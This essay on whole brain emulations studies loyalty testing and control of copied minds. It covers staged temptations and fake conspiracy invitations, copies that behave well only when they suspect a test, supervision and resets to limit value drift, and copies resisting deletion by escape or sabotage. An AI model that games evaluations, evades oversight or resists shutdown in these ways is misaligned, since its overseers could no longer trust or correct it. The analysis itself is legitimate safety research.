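Parfit considered a case almost exactly like B's. He imagines a teletransporter that scans a traveller on Earth, destroys his body and builds a replica on Mars out of new matter. A newer model leaves the traveller alive but damages his heart, so he will die within days. His replica promises to care for his family and finish his book. Parfit says this traveller is on the *branch line*. Most people feel that the traveller is simply about to die, but Parfit concluded that the traveller's prospects are about as good as ordinary survival.

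His best evidence came from a sleeping pill. He would stay awake for an hour after taking it, but the next day he would remember nothing of the second half-hour. During that time he was on a psychological branch line too. If he solved a practical problem then, he had to write himself a letter about it, and he once found such a letter under his razor. B would leave notes for her successors for the same reason. Yet people who take such a pill don't expect to die at bedtime. If the memories and intentions of that half-hour vanish completely, the pill-taker has no more psychological continuity with himself the next morning than B has with C.

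Someone who thinks B dies can reply that the partygoer wakes up in the morning with the same brain. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and has the same conscious states. If someone kills Chalmers and spares the twin, Chalmers dies, and the twin's survival is at most some consolation. By five o'clock, C is a slightly imperfect twin of B in this sense. This seems the best argument against Parfit, but it is harder to apply to emulations, who have no brains of their own. If the operator resets B, the same hardware carries on from the four o'clock state. It is hard to say what the partygoer's brain preserves that the hardware does not, apart from faint traces of the evening.

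Chalmers's two main arguments about uploading concern the move from brain to computer. In the first, a machine uploads Dave without harming his brain, which leaves BioDave and DigiDave. BioDave seems to be Dave, and DigiDave only a copy, so it is hard to see why destroying the brain should make DigiDave Dave. Chalmers thinks the best reply is that Dave survives as both, though he is identical to neither. The second argument replaces one per cent of Dave's brain each month with circuits that work in the same way. No single month seems to kill him, so he seems to survive all hundred, and it is unclear why replacing the whole brain in an instant should be different. The best reply here is that the person survives because of the intermediate stages. Chalmers leans towards thinking that people would survive destructive uploading, but says he would hesitate before undergoing it.

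The argument from gradual replacement would reassure an emulation moving to another machine, because her latest state would go with her, but it doesn't help B, whose latest state would be lost. The idea that Dave survives as both is more useful, but mainly to the lawyer at four o'clock, who can say that she will survive as C whatever happens to B. In a postscript to his paper *Survival and Identity*, David Lewis explained why this reassurance applies before the split. On his account, two people already share the lawyer's thoughts at four, and neither can yet think about herself alone. They can therefore only wish jointly to survive, and that wish comes true if at least one of them does. After the split, B can form an indexical preference that *she* survive, which C's survival cannot satisfy.

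The essay *my attitude towards death* distinguishes between caring about continuity and caring about similarity. If B cared about similarity instead of continuity, she might still identify with C, because a person who cares about similarity can identify with many successors, including some with no direct connection to her. The essay suggests that in a world with copying, people could come to want a copy to survive instead of wanting to survive themselves. This belief would be more useful than Parfit's to a worker in B's position, but it is much less common among philosophers. According to Chalmers, most philosophers think survival requires some continuity or connectedness over time.

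### What philosophers think about teletransporters

Shulman cited a 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophers thought a person survives teletransportation. In 2020, Bourget and Chalmers repeated the question and added one about replacing a brain with a digital emulation (*Philosophers on Philosophy*, 2023). The table gives the percentages who accepted or leaned towards each answer.

| Question and respondents | Survival | Death | Other |
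|---|---|---|---|
| Teletransporter, 2009 | 36.2 | 31.1 | 32.7 |
| Teletransporter, 2020, comparable departments | 36.0 | 34.3 | 29.7 |
| Teletransporter, 2020, all respondents | 35.2 | 40.1 | 24.8 |
| Mind uploading, 2020, all respondents | 27.5 | 54.2 | 18.4 |

Only the first two rows can be compared over time, because they include people who skipped the question under "other", while the last two leave them out. Opinion had moved slightly towards "death" since Shulman wrote. Among philosophers who took part both times, the share choosing "survival" fell from 39.5 to 35.9 per cent.

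People's answers largely follow their theories of identity. According to Chalmers, in 2009 philosophers who thought identity depends on psychology chose survival over death by 67 per cent to 22, while those who thought it depends on biology chose death over survival by 70 per cent to 12.

Emulations may be more likely than the survey's respondents to regard uploading as survival. Some respondents probably doubted that an emulation would be conscious, since only 39 per cent of those asked in the same survey thought that any future AI system would be. An emulation is unlikely to doubt her own consciousness. If she agreed to a destructive scan, she probably expected to survive it. Chalmers predicts that most people will come to regard uploading as survival once their friends have gone through it gradually and still behave as they did before.

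However, neither question describes B's position, because in both, one person goes in and one comes out. Shulman acknowledges that the teletransporter question concerns a person's descendants, not her copy-siblings. A philosopher could happily step into the machine and still object to being the traveller left behind with a damaged heart.

In *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many* (2018), Sara Weaver and John Turri asked ordinary people about duplicates. Participants consistently judged that the same person could exist in two places at once, which many philosophers had assumed people would reject. That should make it easier for somebody to regard all her copies as herself before she makes them. But the participants were judging characters in stories, and someone could believe that a character is in two places and still refuse to be deleted as a copy. The philosophers' surveys also measure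 beliefs about survival. Respondents were not asked whether they would approve of a working life in which copies are regularly deleted, or whether they would accept deletion if they were the copy.

### Monks who deny the self and fear losing it

Buddhist philosophers have long taught that people fear death because they mistakenly believe in a lasting self. In *Death and the Self* (2018), Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues tested whether people who give up the belief also lose the fear. They compared Tibetan monastics living in India with lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Indian Hindus and Americans.

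The monastics professed the doctrine. Participants rated how much they would resemble their present selves in a week, a year and five years, on a scale from 0 (completely different) to 100 (exactly the same). Americans averaged 78.7 and monastics 6.1. Ninety-five per cent of the monastics said they coped with the prospect of death by reflecting that no self stays the same over time.

Yet the monastics feared the loss of the self, which their doctrine is supposed to make harmless, more than any other group did. Participants responded to four statements about this fear, such as that the destruction of their personality would frighten them if they died in a year. On a scale where 7 meant the most fear, the monastics averaged 5.74 and the other groups between 3.04 and 3.63. Tibetan scholars averaged 2.23 when they answered as they thought a good Buddhist should. When Nichols and colleagues combined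 the scores for all aspects of death, the monastics were about as afraid as most other groups, so their extra fear was specifically of losing the self.

The monastics were also less willing to give up life for somebody else. Participants imagined that they had six months to live and a single dose of medicine that would add six more. If they refused it, the dose would go to a stranger with the same illness who was very much like them. The stranger's gain varied from a month or less to more than five years. Even when the stranger would gain over five years, 72 per cent of 240 monastics kept the medicine, compared with between 26 and 34 per cent of the Hindus and Americans.

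Nichols and colleagues suspect that the monastics believed the doctrine but couldn't feel it. Remembering past experiences and imagining future ones gives people a strong sense of being one continuing person, whatever they think on reflection. Buddhist philosophers similarly distinguish a belief in the self that argument can remove from an instinctive one that only prolonged meditation can remove. None of the participants were long-term meditators. An emulated lawyer would keep the human habit of looking ahead, so at five to five she could find herself planning dinner regardless of what she believed about Relation R.

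The result does not transfer directly to copies. The monastics denied that anything of the self lasts, while a follower of Parfit thinks that most of what matters about B lasts in C, which is a more comforting thought. Parfit himself wrote that his view made his death seem less bad, though he doubted he would ever fully lose the opposite intuition. The participants were also answering hypothetical questions about a death they did not expect soon. So the study, like the surveys, measures attitudes beforehand, but it measures fear and stated choices instead of beliefs. It is good evidence that an operator cannot infer how a copy feels about deletion from her philosophy.

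### Dying for a cause

Shulman suggests that a soldier who would die for her country might do so a hundred million times, provided that other copies could take up her projects and commitments. She would not need a special theory of identity to accept this.

A copy who is deleted loses much less than an ordinary soldier who dies. The questionnaire that Nichols and colleagues used divides the fear of death into six parts, including unfinished ambitions, the loss of one's place in society and the effect on family and friends. If B has a sibling, the sibling can finish the case and have dinner with their daughter. The main thing left for B to fear is her own end, which is the part that troubled the monastics.

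Each death also achieves far less. A soldier's death may save her platoon, but B's deletion only makes room for another tax lawyer. On the earlier figures, the group would lose two thirds of a peak hour's work for each hour that B kept running as an ordinary emulation. Hardly anyone would die just to prevent that loss. To accept deletion, B would have to see it as part of a policy with an enormous total effect. Similarly, a soldier may hold an unimportant position because her army would lose if every soldier chose for herself.

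In the 2020 survey, 30.6 per cent of philosophers accepted or leaned towards consequentialism. A consequentialist is used to thinking about totals, so her view of deletion would depend on what she counts. If only the amount of happiness or useful work matters, replacing B with an equally happy and more productive copy makes nothing worse. If a frustrated wish to go on living also counts as a harm, a machine that runs one-hour copies could cause thousands of such harms a year, and she might object to the whole system. Because she would be loyal to results rather than to her clan, she should give way to a stranger's copy as readily as to her own sibling, and she might resist deletion if she thought the firm was doing harm.

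Psychologists have compared people who would die for a group with people who merely think doing so is right. William Swann and colleagues study *identity fusion*, the feeling of oneness with a group or person that also appeared in the research on twins. In *Dying and Killing for One's Group* (2010), they asked Spaniards to imagine a runaway trolley about to kill five of their compatriots. Those who felt fused with Spain tended to say they would jump in front of the trolley, while the others were reluctant. The fused participants said they would do the same for other Europeans but not for Americans.

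*Contemplating the Ultimate Sacrifice* (2014), by Swann, Ángel Gómez and colleagues, reports a later series of experiments. Over 90 per cent of participants agreed that sacrificing oneself to save five others was the moral choice, but only strongly fused people generally preferred to do it. Weakly fused people were more willing to die when their death would save more lives, but the number saved made no difference to strongly fused people. Time pressure made strongly fused people more willing to die and weakly fused people less willing.

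This suggests that attachment to a group is a more reliable basis for a superorganism than calculation. A copy in her last minutes will be under a lot of pressure, and if she accepted her death because she had worked out that it was worthwhile, she may change her mind. If she feels at one with her siblings, she may not need to work it out. But every participant was answering a question about an imaginary trolley. Haste makes the experiment a little more like facing deletion, though hurrying an answer is still very different from expecting to die.

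### The copy's last hour

Hanson expects this problem to be mild in practice. The emulations he describes see a short-lived copy as a part of themselves that they chose not to remember, and don't think of its end as death. In his TED talk *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, he says such a copy can think of herself as a separate creature with a short life, and hate it, or as part of a longer-lived person who will not remember this part. He expects emulations to take the second attitude because it helps them get along. His 1994 essay also gave an evolutionary reason. Emulations who didn't mind such endings would take profitable risks that others refused, and would come to outnumber them.

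The lawyer chose not to remember, and B remembers making that choice, but B's memories are misleading in one respect. Suppose the original has sent out a copy every working day for ten years. She remembers making each decision and then carrying on with her life, because the deleted copies left her no memories. So B has inherited about 2,500 reassuring memories of copying and none of deletion. They might keep her calm all afternoon, but they have not prepared her to be the one who is deleted. Anything earlier copies learned about facing their last minutes was lost when they were deleted, unless they wrote it down.

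The operator can end B's run without her consent, so resisting would not necessarily save her, but it could make her a worse worker. If a one-hour copy spent her last ten minutes dreading deletion instead of working, her advantage over an ordinary emulation would fall from a factor of 3 to 2.5. Active resistance would matter even if it were rare. If one copy in a thousand tried to escape or sabotaged her work, a machine running one-hour copies would produce about nine such cases a year. The share of people who accept deletion in a survey is a poor guide to this rate, because an operator needs almost every copy of the same person to accept deletion.

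An operator who doubted that B would accept deletion could store her final state instead of erasing it. Chalmers says that many people would regard reactivating a preserved brain as waking from a long coma, and B could see her own storage the same way. Like the partygoer, she would then have somebody who might wake up and continue from where she left off. Keeping this promise would cost the operator little more than the storage. How much it comforted her would depend on whether she thought anybody would have a reason to restart her once her tax work was finished.

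## Choosing and testing templates

The organisation that pays for a candidate's scan, the sponsor, would want her to be very good at the work, to accept deletion calmly and to be loyal to its aim. Few people are likely to meet all these conditions, and an ordinary interview would not identify them. A candidate's philosophy is also a poor guide to how copies of her would behave just before deletion, but the sponsor could run the copies and find out.

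### How rare suitable people are

Suppose one person in 1,000 would accept deletion and stay loyal, one in 10,000 has the necessary ability, and the two traits are independent. One person in ten million then has both, or about 800 of the 8 billion people alive. A sponsor needs only one, but 1,000 volunteers taken at random would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including a suitable person. For an even chance, the sponsor would need about seven million volunteers.

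A sponsor could do much better by looking for ability first. Exam results, earnings and cases won are fairly easy to check, while nobody has a record of accepting deletion. About 800,000 people are able enough, and the sponsor would need to screen only about 1,000 of them, on average, to find one with the right disposition. Hanson expects the 1,000 most productive clans to earn most wages, and their members to be about as elite as billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. If sponsors chose the 1,000 people to copy for those clans on ability alone, about one of them would also have the right disposition.

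Requiring the disposition means giving up some ability. If ability is normally distributed, the most able of 8 billion people is about 6.4 standard deviations above the average, and the most able of the 8 million with the disposition is about 5.3 above it. Using Hanson's contracts would mean giving up less. If one person in ten would accept a fixed deletion date as a term of employment, the most able of them would be only about 0.4 standard deviations below the most able person alive.

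How much ability a sponsor should give up to get a template who accepts deletion depends on the job. On work that suits one-hour copies, a willing template produces about three times as much per hardware hour as an equally able one who insists on running as an ordinary emulation. She would still be the better choice if her peak productivity were half her rival's. For writing a book, the sponsor should take the most able person it can get.

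Real volunteers would not be a random sample. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson points out that anyone who agrees to a destructive scan must expect decent treatment as an emulation. He thinks the first volunteers would be high earners, who have a lot to lose and can bargain. A sponsor that planned to delete their copies every hour would have to get their consent or deceive them.

In *Modest Superintelligences* (2012), Wei Dai prioritizes ability when choosing a template, imagining ten billion emulations of the mathematician John von Neumann, or someone comparable, each running at ten times human speed under controls like those in Shulman's paper. Dai argues that 10,000 copies of the most intelligent person would achieve far more than the 10,000 most intelligent people, partly because the 10,000th person is much less productive than the first.

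An earlier stage of Dai's plan uses biological clones, raised from birth to work together towards a chosen goal. One reader replied that instilling a goal very reliably seemed more fantastical than increasing intelligence. Another suggested training more clones than necessary and keeping those who turned out well. A third pointed out that clones would regress towards the mean. If genes explain half the variation in ability and the original is one in a billion, a typical clone would be only about one in 750.

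Emulation avoids this loss because it copies the adult brain, including whatever upbringing and luck contributed. But the sponsor also gets the adult's existing loyalties. It could try to strengthen the useful ones, as Shulman suggests, by testing different kinds of training on her copies. It could also scan somebody younger, whose loyalties would be less settled but whose abilities would also be less certain.

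### Staged situations

The strongest tests begin only after the scan. Shulman proposes psychological tests, staged situations and direct inspection of the running software. The tax lawyer's firm would first prepare a saved state. In Bostrom's example, the emulation remembers years of training and graduating at the top of his class, then a holiday, a good night's sleep, a rousing speech and stirring music.

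The firm would then start many copies from this state and give each a different temptation. A rival offers to buy a client's file from one copy. Another finds an open network connection ten minutes before her deletion. A third learns that nobody will check her work. Bostrom also suggests fake invitations to join a conspiracy. If any copy fails, the firm changes the training, saves a new state and starts again. If they all pass, it deletes the tested copies and keeps the saved state, which the tests have not altered.

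An employer can tempt a human recruit only a few times before she notices. Copies of an emulation don't remember each other's tests, so a firm can test the same person thousands of times. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon proposes testing people this way and then giving them carefully designed roles. She thinks this could make an organisation far more predictable than its individual members, but warns that moral objections might prevent it. Those objections would be serious, because the firm would be deceiving and deleting thousands of copies that may well be conscious people.

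Inspecting the software might help catch a copy who behaves well while planning something else. Hanson expects that emulations will be able to read the surface of each other's minds by putting matching brain areas into matching states. Bostrom thinks reliable lie detection may be easier with emulations than with other AI systems, which may have hidden compartments. But if scientists still understand brains poorly, inspection might show that a copy is lying now but not what she would do under a temptation she has never considered. The sponsor would therefore have to rely mostly on behaviour.

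Ability should be easier to test than loyalty. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) thinks a few dozen copies with life-or-death incentives would be enough to show what a worker can do, and he suggests threatening later copies with pain if they do worse. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, objected that this approach works only if tasks stay fairly uniform. If workers ran a thousand times faster than a human owner who checked on them once a day, they would experience about three years between checks, and their jobs might have changed completely by then.

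### What a clean record proves

If each copy fails with probability *p*, the chance that *n* copies all pass is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For 3,000 copies, this chance is 5 per cent when *p* is about one in 1,000. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate after 3,000 clean trials is therefore about one in 1,000. At that rate, a billion copies would include about a million failures. In general, the bound after *n* clean trials is about 3/*n*.

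| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows among a billion copies |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The true rate may be much lower than the bound, or zero. For a billion one-hour workers, three million one-hour trials would add 0.3 per cent to the hardware bill, while three billion trials would quadruple it. A tax firm could probably tolerate one disloyal copy in 1,000 because it can insure against the damage, but a government using copies to guard its nuclear weapons could not.

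These figures assume that the trials resemble the work and vary in the same ways the work does. If 3,000 copies of one state face exactly the same situation, they will nearly all do the same thing, so the firm learns little more than it would from one trial. The firm can draw a representative sample of ordinary tax cases, but it cannot sample the tricks of an enemy who has studied the copies and is looking for a situation the tests left out.

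A clean record is also less convincing when the sponsor has tested many candidates. Suppose it tests 1,000 people, of whom one never fails and each of the others fails in one situation in 1,000. About 50 of the others will pass 3,000 trials by luck, so a candidate who passes has only about a 2 per cent chance of being the reliable one. With 10,000 trials each, the chance that any of the others passes is less than 5 per cent. The sponsor could run this many trials because it could drop each candidate at her first failure. The greater difficulty is that, if scanning is destructive, all 1,000 people must give up their bodies before testing starts, though only one will be chosen.

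Bostrom says in a note that confidence falls as an emulation's mental state moves away from the one the sponsor tested. If the lawyer's copies will work ten-hour days, one-hour trials don't test how they behave in the other nine hours. Further training also makes the old results less relevant. For changes intended to make emulations more intelligent, Bostrom suggests altering a few copies first and letting unaltered ones examine them before any others receive the change. But the unaltered copies would be judging minds more intelligent than their own, with tests that nobody had tried on such minds. He recommends small steps and long trials, which would slow the sponsor down in a race with competitors.

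### Copies who suspect a test

The same note warns that a clever emulation may guess that she is in a simulation. She might then refuse a bribe because she thinks it is fake, but accept a later one if she is sure it is real. The firm would have learned only how well she behaves when she suspects a test.

Hanson expects emulations to agree that their employers may sometimes place them in simulations they cannot tell from reality. He sees an advantage in this, because anyone in an unusual situation would suspect a test and so be especially loyal and reliable. If the suspicion is just as strong in real emergencies, the employer gets the behaviour it wants without having to find out what the worker would do without that suspicion.

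Whether this works depends on how often the employer runs tests and what a worker loses by failing one. Suppose a disloyal copy believes there is a probability *q* that an offer is a test. She gains *G* by accepting if the offer is real and loses *L* if it is a test, so she will accept when (1 − *q*)*G* is greater than *qL*. If nine of every ten offers are tests, *q* is 0.9, and she will accept only if the gain is more than nine times the loss.

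Testing the saved state before work begins would not produce that ratio. Suppose the firm runs 3,000 trials and then makes a billion copies, one in 1,000 of which receives a real offer. The copies will receive a million real offers, so a copy who knows these figures should put the chance that an offer is a test at 0.3 per cent. To raise that chance to 90 per cent, the firm would have to stage nine million offers among the working copies. This would involve fewer than 1 per cent of the copies, so continual testing would be practical.

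A bigger problem is that some copies have little to lose by failing a test. An emulation with a career and a retirement fund has a lot to lose, but a selfish one-hour copy, who has no reason to fear dismissal, has almost nothing. The suspicion of being tested would therefore work well to deter Hanson's long-lived emulations, and copies who care whether the firm keeps using their saved state, but would work poorly on short-lived selfish ones.

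Testing would also fail when a copy can tell that the situation is real. A firm can easily fake a message from a rival, but a rebellion would be much harder to fake. Hanson expects that filling a virtual world with intelligent characters would usually be too expensive. A soldier surrounded by thousands of people arguing about whether to overthrow the government would have good reason to think it was really happening. So the tests would be least informative about rebellion, the betrayal a government fears most.

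### Whether loyalty costs agility

Hanson objects in *Shulman On Superorgs* that extra loyalty would probably reduce mental agility, and better testing would not answer this objection. If extra loyalty were an improvement with no drawbacks, genetic and cultural evolution should already have produced it.

The genetic half of this argument is weak. Selection favoured traits that left more descendants, and an ancestor who died for unrelated teammates usually left fewer. Extreme devotion could therefore have stayed rare even if it didn't impair thinking. A sponsor that decides who is copied can remove that penalty. The cultural half is harder to answer. Armies, churches and firms have always wanted clever people to be more devoted, and presumably would have made them so if it were easy. But they had to work with large numbers of recruits and could not copy the rare member who was both brilliant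 and devoted.

Hanson's dispute with Caplan offers some evidence on how loyalty and ability go together. Caplan thinks a forecast of the emulation economy depends entirely on which people get copied, and says in a reply Hanson reprinted in *My Questions For Bryan* that no simple standard theory covers this. In a 2016 review for the economics website Econlib, he argued that sponsors would choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who serve their employers without complaint. In *Robin's Turing Test*, he explains that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners don't have to spend resources forcing them to comply.

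Hanson looked for research on docility while writing *The Future of Slavery*. Psychologists group it with submissiveness and dependence. People with these traits tend to be more neurotic, more agreeable and less open to new ideas. Agreeable people tend to be better workers in most present-day jobs, but neurotic people tend to be worse, and whether openness helps depends on the work. He found no data on docility among slaves, but he found that buyers in the American South paid more for slaves sold with a guarantee that they would not run away.

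In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson says the closest comparison for emulations is the few hundred most productive people alive. These people are not motivated by threats of pain, which he thinks are useful only for the most routine physical labour, not for work that requires creativity, careful thought or initiative.

This is a good argument against copying the most docile people, but it applies less to Shulman's superorganisms, because someone can be devoted to a cause without being docile. A soldier who would die for her country may still argue with her officers, and a person who obeys whoever is in charge might also obey a thief who had stolen her saved state. Several traits that Hanson expects among successful emulations, including conscientiousness, agreeableness and low neuroticism, also seem compatible with loyalty. Bostrom points out that emulations who worry about death would be less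 productive, so an employer who selected only for output would reject some of those least able to accept deletion.

More devotion could still make a group worse at noticing its mistakes by making its members reluctant to criticise a shared plan. A sponsor could measure this by training groups of copies to different degrees of devotion and comparing their work. Until someone can run this experiment, Hanson's objection is a reason to expect some harm from pushing loyalty beyond its natural range, but not from finding a person who is already unusually loyal.

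### One template's range of talents

A clan copied from one person is limited to her talents. Bostrom suggests starting with someone gifted in many fields and training copies of her in different ones. One copy learns accounting, another learns electrical engineering, and each becomes the template for more copies with her speciality. The clan gains a wide range of skills, but all its specialists have the same aptitudes and blind spots.

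Such people are rare, as Bostrom acknowledges. Suppose a sponsor wants someone who is among the best one in 1,000 at law, engineering and sales. If the three talents were independent, only eight people in the world would qualify, and the chance that any of them also had the one-in-1,000 disposition would be less than 1 per cent. If the sponsor sought a different person for each job, every post would have 8,000 candidates with both the talent and the disposition. Talents tend to go together, so the real difference would be smaller, but three specialists would still usually be easier to find than one person with all three talents.

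Hanson expects emulation teams to combine different sources of information and styles of thinking, which would favour mixing clans. Dai's 10,000 copies of one genius would do best on problems where one exceptional mind matters more than variety. Bostrom accepts that the greatest diversity might require more than one original template. A group made from several templates could still be a superorganism, but its members could not rely on feeling that they were all the same person, so they would need to be loyal to something other than their own copies.

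### Loyalty to the sponsor, the clan or a cause

To learn why a copy resists bribes, and not only whether she does, the firm also needs to test her in situations where her possible loyalties conflict. The table shows how the tax lawyer might respond if she were devoted to the firm, to her copies or to fair taxation.

| Staged situation | Devoted to the firm | Devoted to her clan | Devoted to fair taxation |
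|---|---|---|---|
| A rival offers money for a client's file | Refuses | Refuses if a scandal would hurt her siblings | Refuses |
| A sibling asks her to hide a costly mistake | Reports it | Hides it | Reports it if it affects somebody's tax |
| The firm orders her to conceal a client's fraud | Obeys | Obeys if the clan benefits | Refuses |

Hanson and Caplan disagree about whether emulations would more often be loyal to their clans or to their owners. In passages that Caplan quotes in *Hanson's Predictions*, Hanson imagines an emulation that can ask perhaps billions of "super-twins" for help and feels like an expatriate among other clans. Caplan replies that robot-like emulations would have no reason to form clans, and would instead identify with their owners' interests and belong to their owners' teams.

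Either of them could be right, depending on which template the sponsor chooses. Somebody who identifies strongly with her copies should accept deletion more easily, but she may also favour them over the firm. Hanson expects clan nepotism to be a worse problem than family nepotism is now. A template devoted to the sponsor avoids that problem, but the firm then has to decide what should happen to her loyalty if the founder dies or a competitor buys the firm. Devotion to a cause can unite copies of several people and survive a change of owner, but it also gives them a reason to disobey.

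Shulman hopes that careful selection, testing and cultivation could give the first emulations a benevolent character. Salamon thinks emulations may be safer than other AI because they would have human values, but she illustrated the disadvantage with a picture of marching soldiers. A government could stage an order to conceal a crime and use the results to choose either a lawyer who refuses or one who obeys.

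A sponsor also has to work with the loyalties people already have. Many people have died for a country or a religion but hardly any for a business, so governments and churches would probably find devoted templates more easily than firms would. A firm might have to choose someone devoted to her own clan and then give the clan a reason to care about the firm. Hanson expects clans to buy shares in the firms that employ them, which would help because a copy who hid her sibling's mistake would then cost her own clan money.

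## How far copies may diverge before they are reset

A sponsor that has found a loyal template has tested only one saved state, and every copy begins to change as soon as she starts work. The tax lawyer's copy learns which clients exaggerate and which inspectors will negotiate, but she may also come to resent the firm. Such a change in a copy's aims or loyalties is called *value drift*. Shulman proposes to prevent it by replacing each copy with a fresh one after a short period of work. But a reset removes her knowledge of the clients along with the resentment, so an operator who wants experienced workers has to accept some drift.

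### The best length for a run

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates the trade-off. Suppose each new copy needs *b* days of briefing and the operator resets her after *T* days. Briefing then costs *b*/*T* of a day's work for every day she runs. Suppose also that her loyalty has a small chance *h* of shifting on any given day, and that once it has shifted, she does harm worth *L* days of work every day until her reset. The chance that she has turned by day *t* is about *ht*, which averages *hT*/2 over the run. The total cost per day is therefore about

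*b*/*T* + *hLT*/2

Longer runs reduce the first term and increase the second. The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, at

*T* = √(2*b*/(*hL*))

and the daily loss is then √(2*bhL*).

Suppose one loyal copy in 10,000 turns disloyal each day (*h* = 0.0001), and each disloyal copy destroys as much as 100 loyal ones produce (*L* = 100). The table compares a copy who answers simple questions about tax returns with one who takes over a long-running dispute.

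| | Simple questions | Long dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing per run (*b*) | 0.1 days | 10 days |
| Best run length (*T*) | 4.5 days | 45 days |
| Output lost to briefing | 2.2 per cent | 22 per cent |
| Output lost to disloyalty | 2.2 per cent | 22 per cent |
| Total loss | 4.5 per cent | 45 per cent |

Resets therefore suit work that a copy can learn quickly, but they greatly hinder work that takes a long time to learn. In the dispute, the firm loses nearly half its output even at the best run length. Letting each copy run for a year would be even worse, because the expected harm would outweigh everything the copy produced.

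If a more stable template made copies a hundred times less likely to turn, the best run on the dispute would last about 447 days and the loss would fall to 4.5 per cent. The firm would then get over 70 per cent more useful work from the same hardware.

The firm could also reduce briefing time per run by saving a new state once one copy has prepared for the job, as in the merger example. If 100 copies start from that state, a ten-day briefing averages 0.1 days per run, and briefing adds as little to the dispute as it does to the simple questions. But this doesn't help with knowledge that only one copy needs, such as how a particular client takes bad news.

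Another possibility is to leave experienced copies running and watch them. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) suggests this for AI systems whose tasks require a lot of context. Systems with less context would supervise and repeatedly retest them. In the example, if supervisors caught each copy an average of two days after she became disloyal, the harm would come to about 2 per cent of output. The firm could employ one supervisor for every three lawyers and still lose less than with resets. However, Finnveden and his co-authors expect such supervisors to prevent catastrophic actions, not to judge the merits of everything an expert does. A disloyal lawyer who gave slightly worse advice might go unnoticed for months.

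The model also treats a copy as equally likely to become disloyal on her first day and her fortieth. If loyalty fades gradually, the risk should start near zero and rise. If it rises steadily to one in 10,000 on day 45, the best runs last about 11 and 51 days, and the losses fall to 1.4 and 29 per cent. Short runs look considerably better on this assumption, so it matters how people actually change.

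### How much people change

Psychologists measure the stability of a trait by testing the same people twice and correlating the scores. The correlation is 1 if everybody keeps the same position relative to the others, and 0 if the first test does not help predict the second. *Personality over time* (2021) combines several early studies and estimates a correlation of 0.96 over one year, which implies about 0.65 over ten years if people change at a constant rate. *Open SOEP* (2019), an analysis of a large German household survey, also reports one-year correlations above 0.9, but it cites an estimate that about 70 per cent of the real differences between people are lasting. If so, change slows down over time, because each person varies around a fixed level instead of drifting ever further from where they began.

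From these figures we can roughly estimate how quickly two copies would grow apart if each changed independently at the ordinary human rate. The table gives the typical difference between them on a personality trait, as a percentage of the typical difference between two strangers. Both columns assume a one-year correlation of 0.96, and the second also assumes that the copies share the lasting 70 per cent.

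| Time since copying | Constant rate of change | 70 per cent lasting |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 days | 3 | 3 |
| 45 days | 10 | 10 |
| 1 year | 28 | 27 |
| 10 years | 75 | 53 |

On either assumption, copies who run for a few days or weeks stay very similar, which supports Shulman's proposal. After ten years, their personalities would differ at least half as much as those of strangers.

Copies of people scanned later in life should change less. *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age* (Roberts and DelVecchio, 2000) combined 152 studies to estimate the correlation between earlier and later trait scores, adjusted to an interval of 6.7 years. The correlation was 0.31 in childhood, 0.54 in the college years and 0.64 at age 30, and it levelled off at about 0.74 between 50 and 70. A sponsor who wanted stability would therefore prefer to scan somebody over 50, although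 a younger person might learn new work more easily.

Correlations do not show a change that everybody shares. If all the lawyer's copies became equally cynical, their scores would still correlate perfectly. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, measured average levels instead, using eight long-running surveys with 166,971 participants. They studied the "Big Five" traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. From one year of age to the next, the averages moved by about 0.02 standard deviations, so a 45-day run would hardly register. Between the ages of 15 and 90, however, average conscientiousness rose and fell by a total of 1.91 standard deviations, though it was only 0.48 higher at 90 than at 15. When Wright and colleagues asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change over a lifetime,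 the respondents rated the Big Five as more stable than nearly everything else. A sponsor who agreed with them would underestimate how far a long-lived template could move.

Intensive training may bring larger changes. *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?* reports an average correlation of 0.56 between students' trait scores in the first and sixth years of medical school, and a rise in agreeableness of 0.72 standard deviations. Some of this change would probably have happened anyway, since personality is still changing quickly at that age. Even so, a firm that gives its template six years of professional education may change her personality as well as her knowledge.

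Loyalty to a firm is also much narrower than a personality trait. *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), which combines many long-term studies, found that narrow aspects of personality were less stable than broad traits. Values seem less stable too. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) cites an Australian study that tested adults two years apart. Correlations between the two tests ranged from 0.26 for valuing power to 0.58 for valuing control over one's own life. Questionnaires about values are often short, so some of this apparent change is probably measurement error.

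Smallenbroek and colleagues tracked people's values for much longer in two groups of Germans: 1,209 highly educated peace activists and sympathisers over 18 years, and 19,566 members of the general population over 26 years. All the values they studied kept changing up to about age 40, though more slowly than in youth. People came to care more about others' welfare and about security and tradition, and less about their own success and power. A clan might welcome such changes in its template. There is less evidence for later ages, since *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* counts only two earlier studies that followed adults' values over a long part of their lives.

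The causes of change matter as much as the average rate. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* lists three that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed for adults: physical decline, life events such as marriage or retirement, and events that affect a whole society, such as wars. A copy who runs for a week would probably go through none of these. One who ran for years would escape physical decline, but she might outlive thousands of her siblings, and no study of human values covers anything like that. Work can strengthen values as well as weaken them. Smallenbroek and colleagues describe a study that tested English police trainees before their training and nine months afterwards. It suggested that people are more likely to develop values they already hold, so a devoted copy doing work she believes in might become more devoted.

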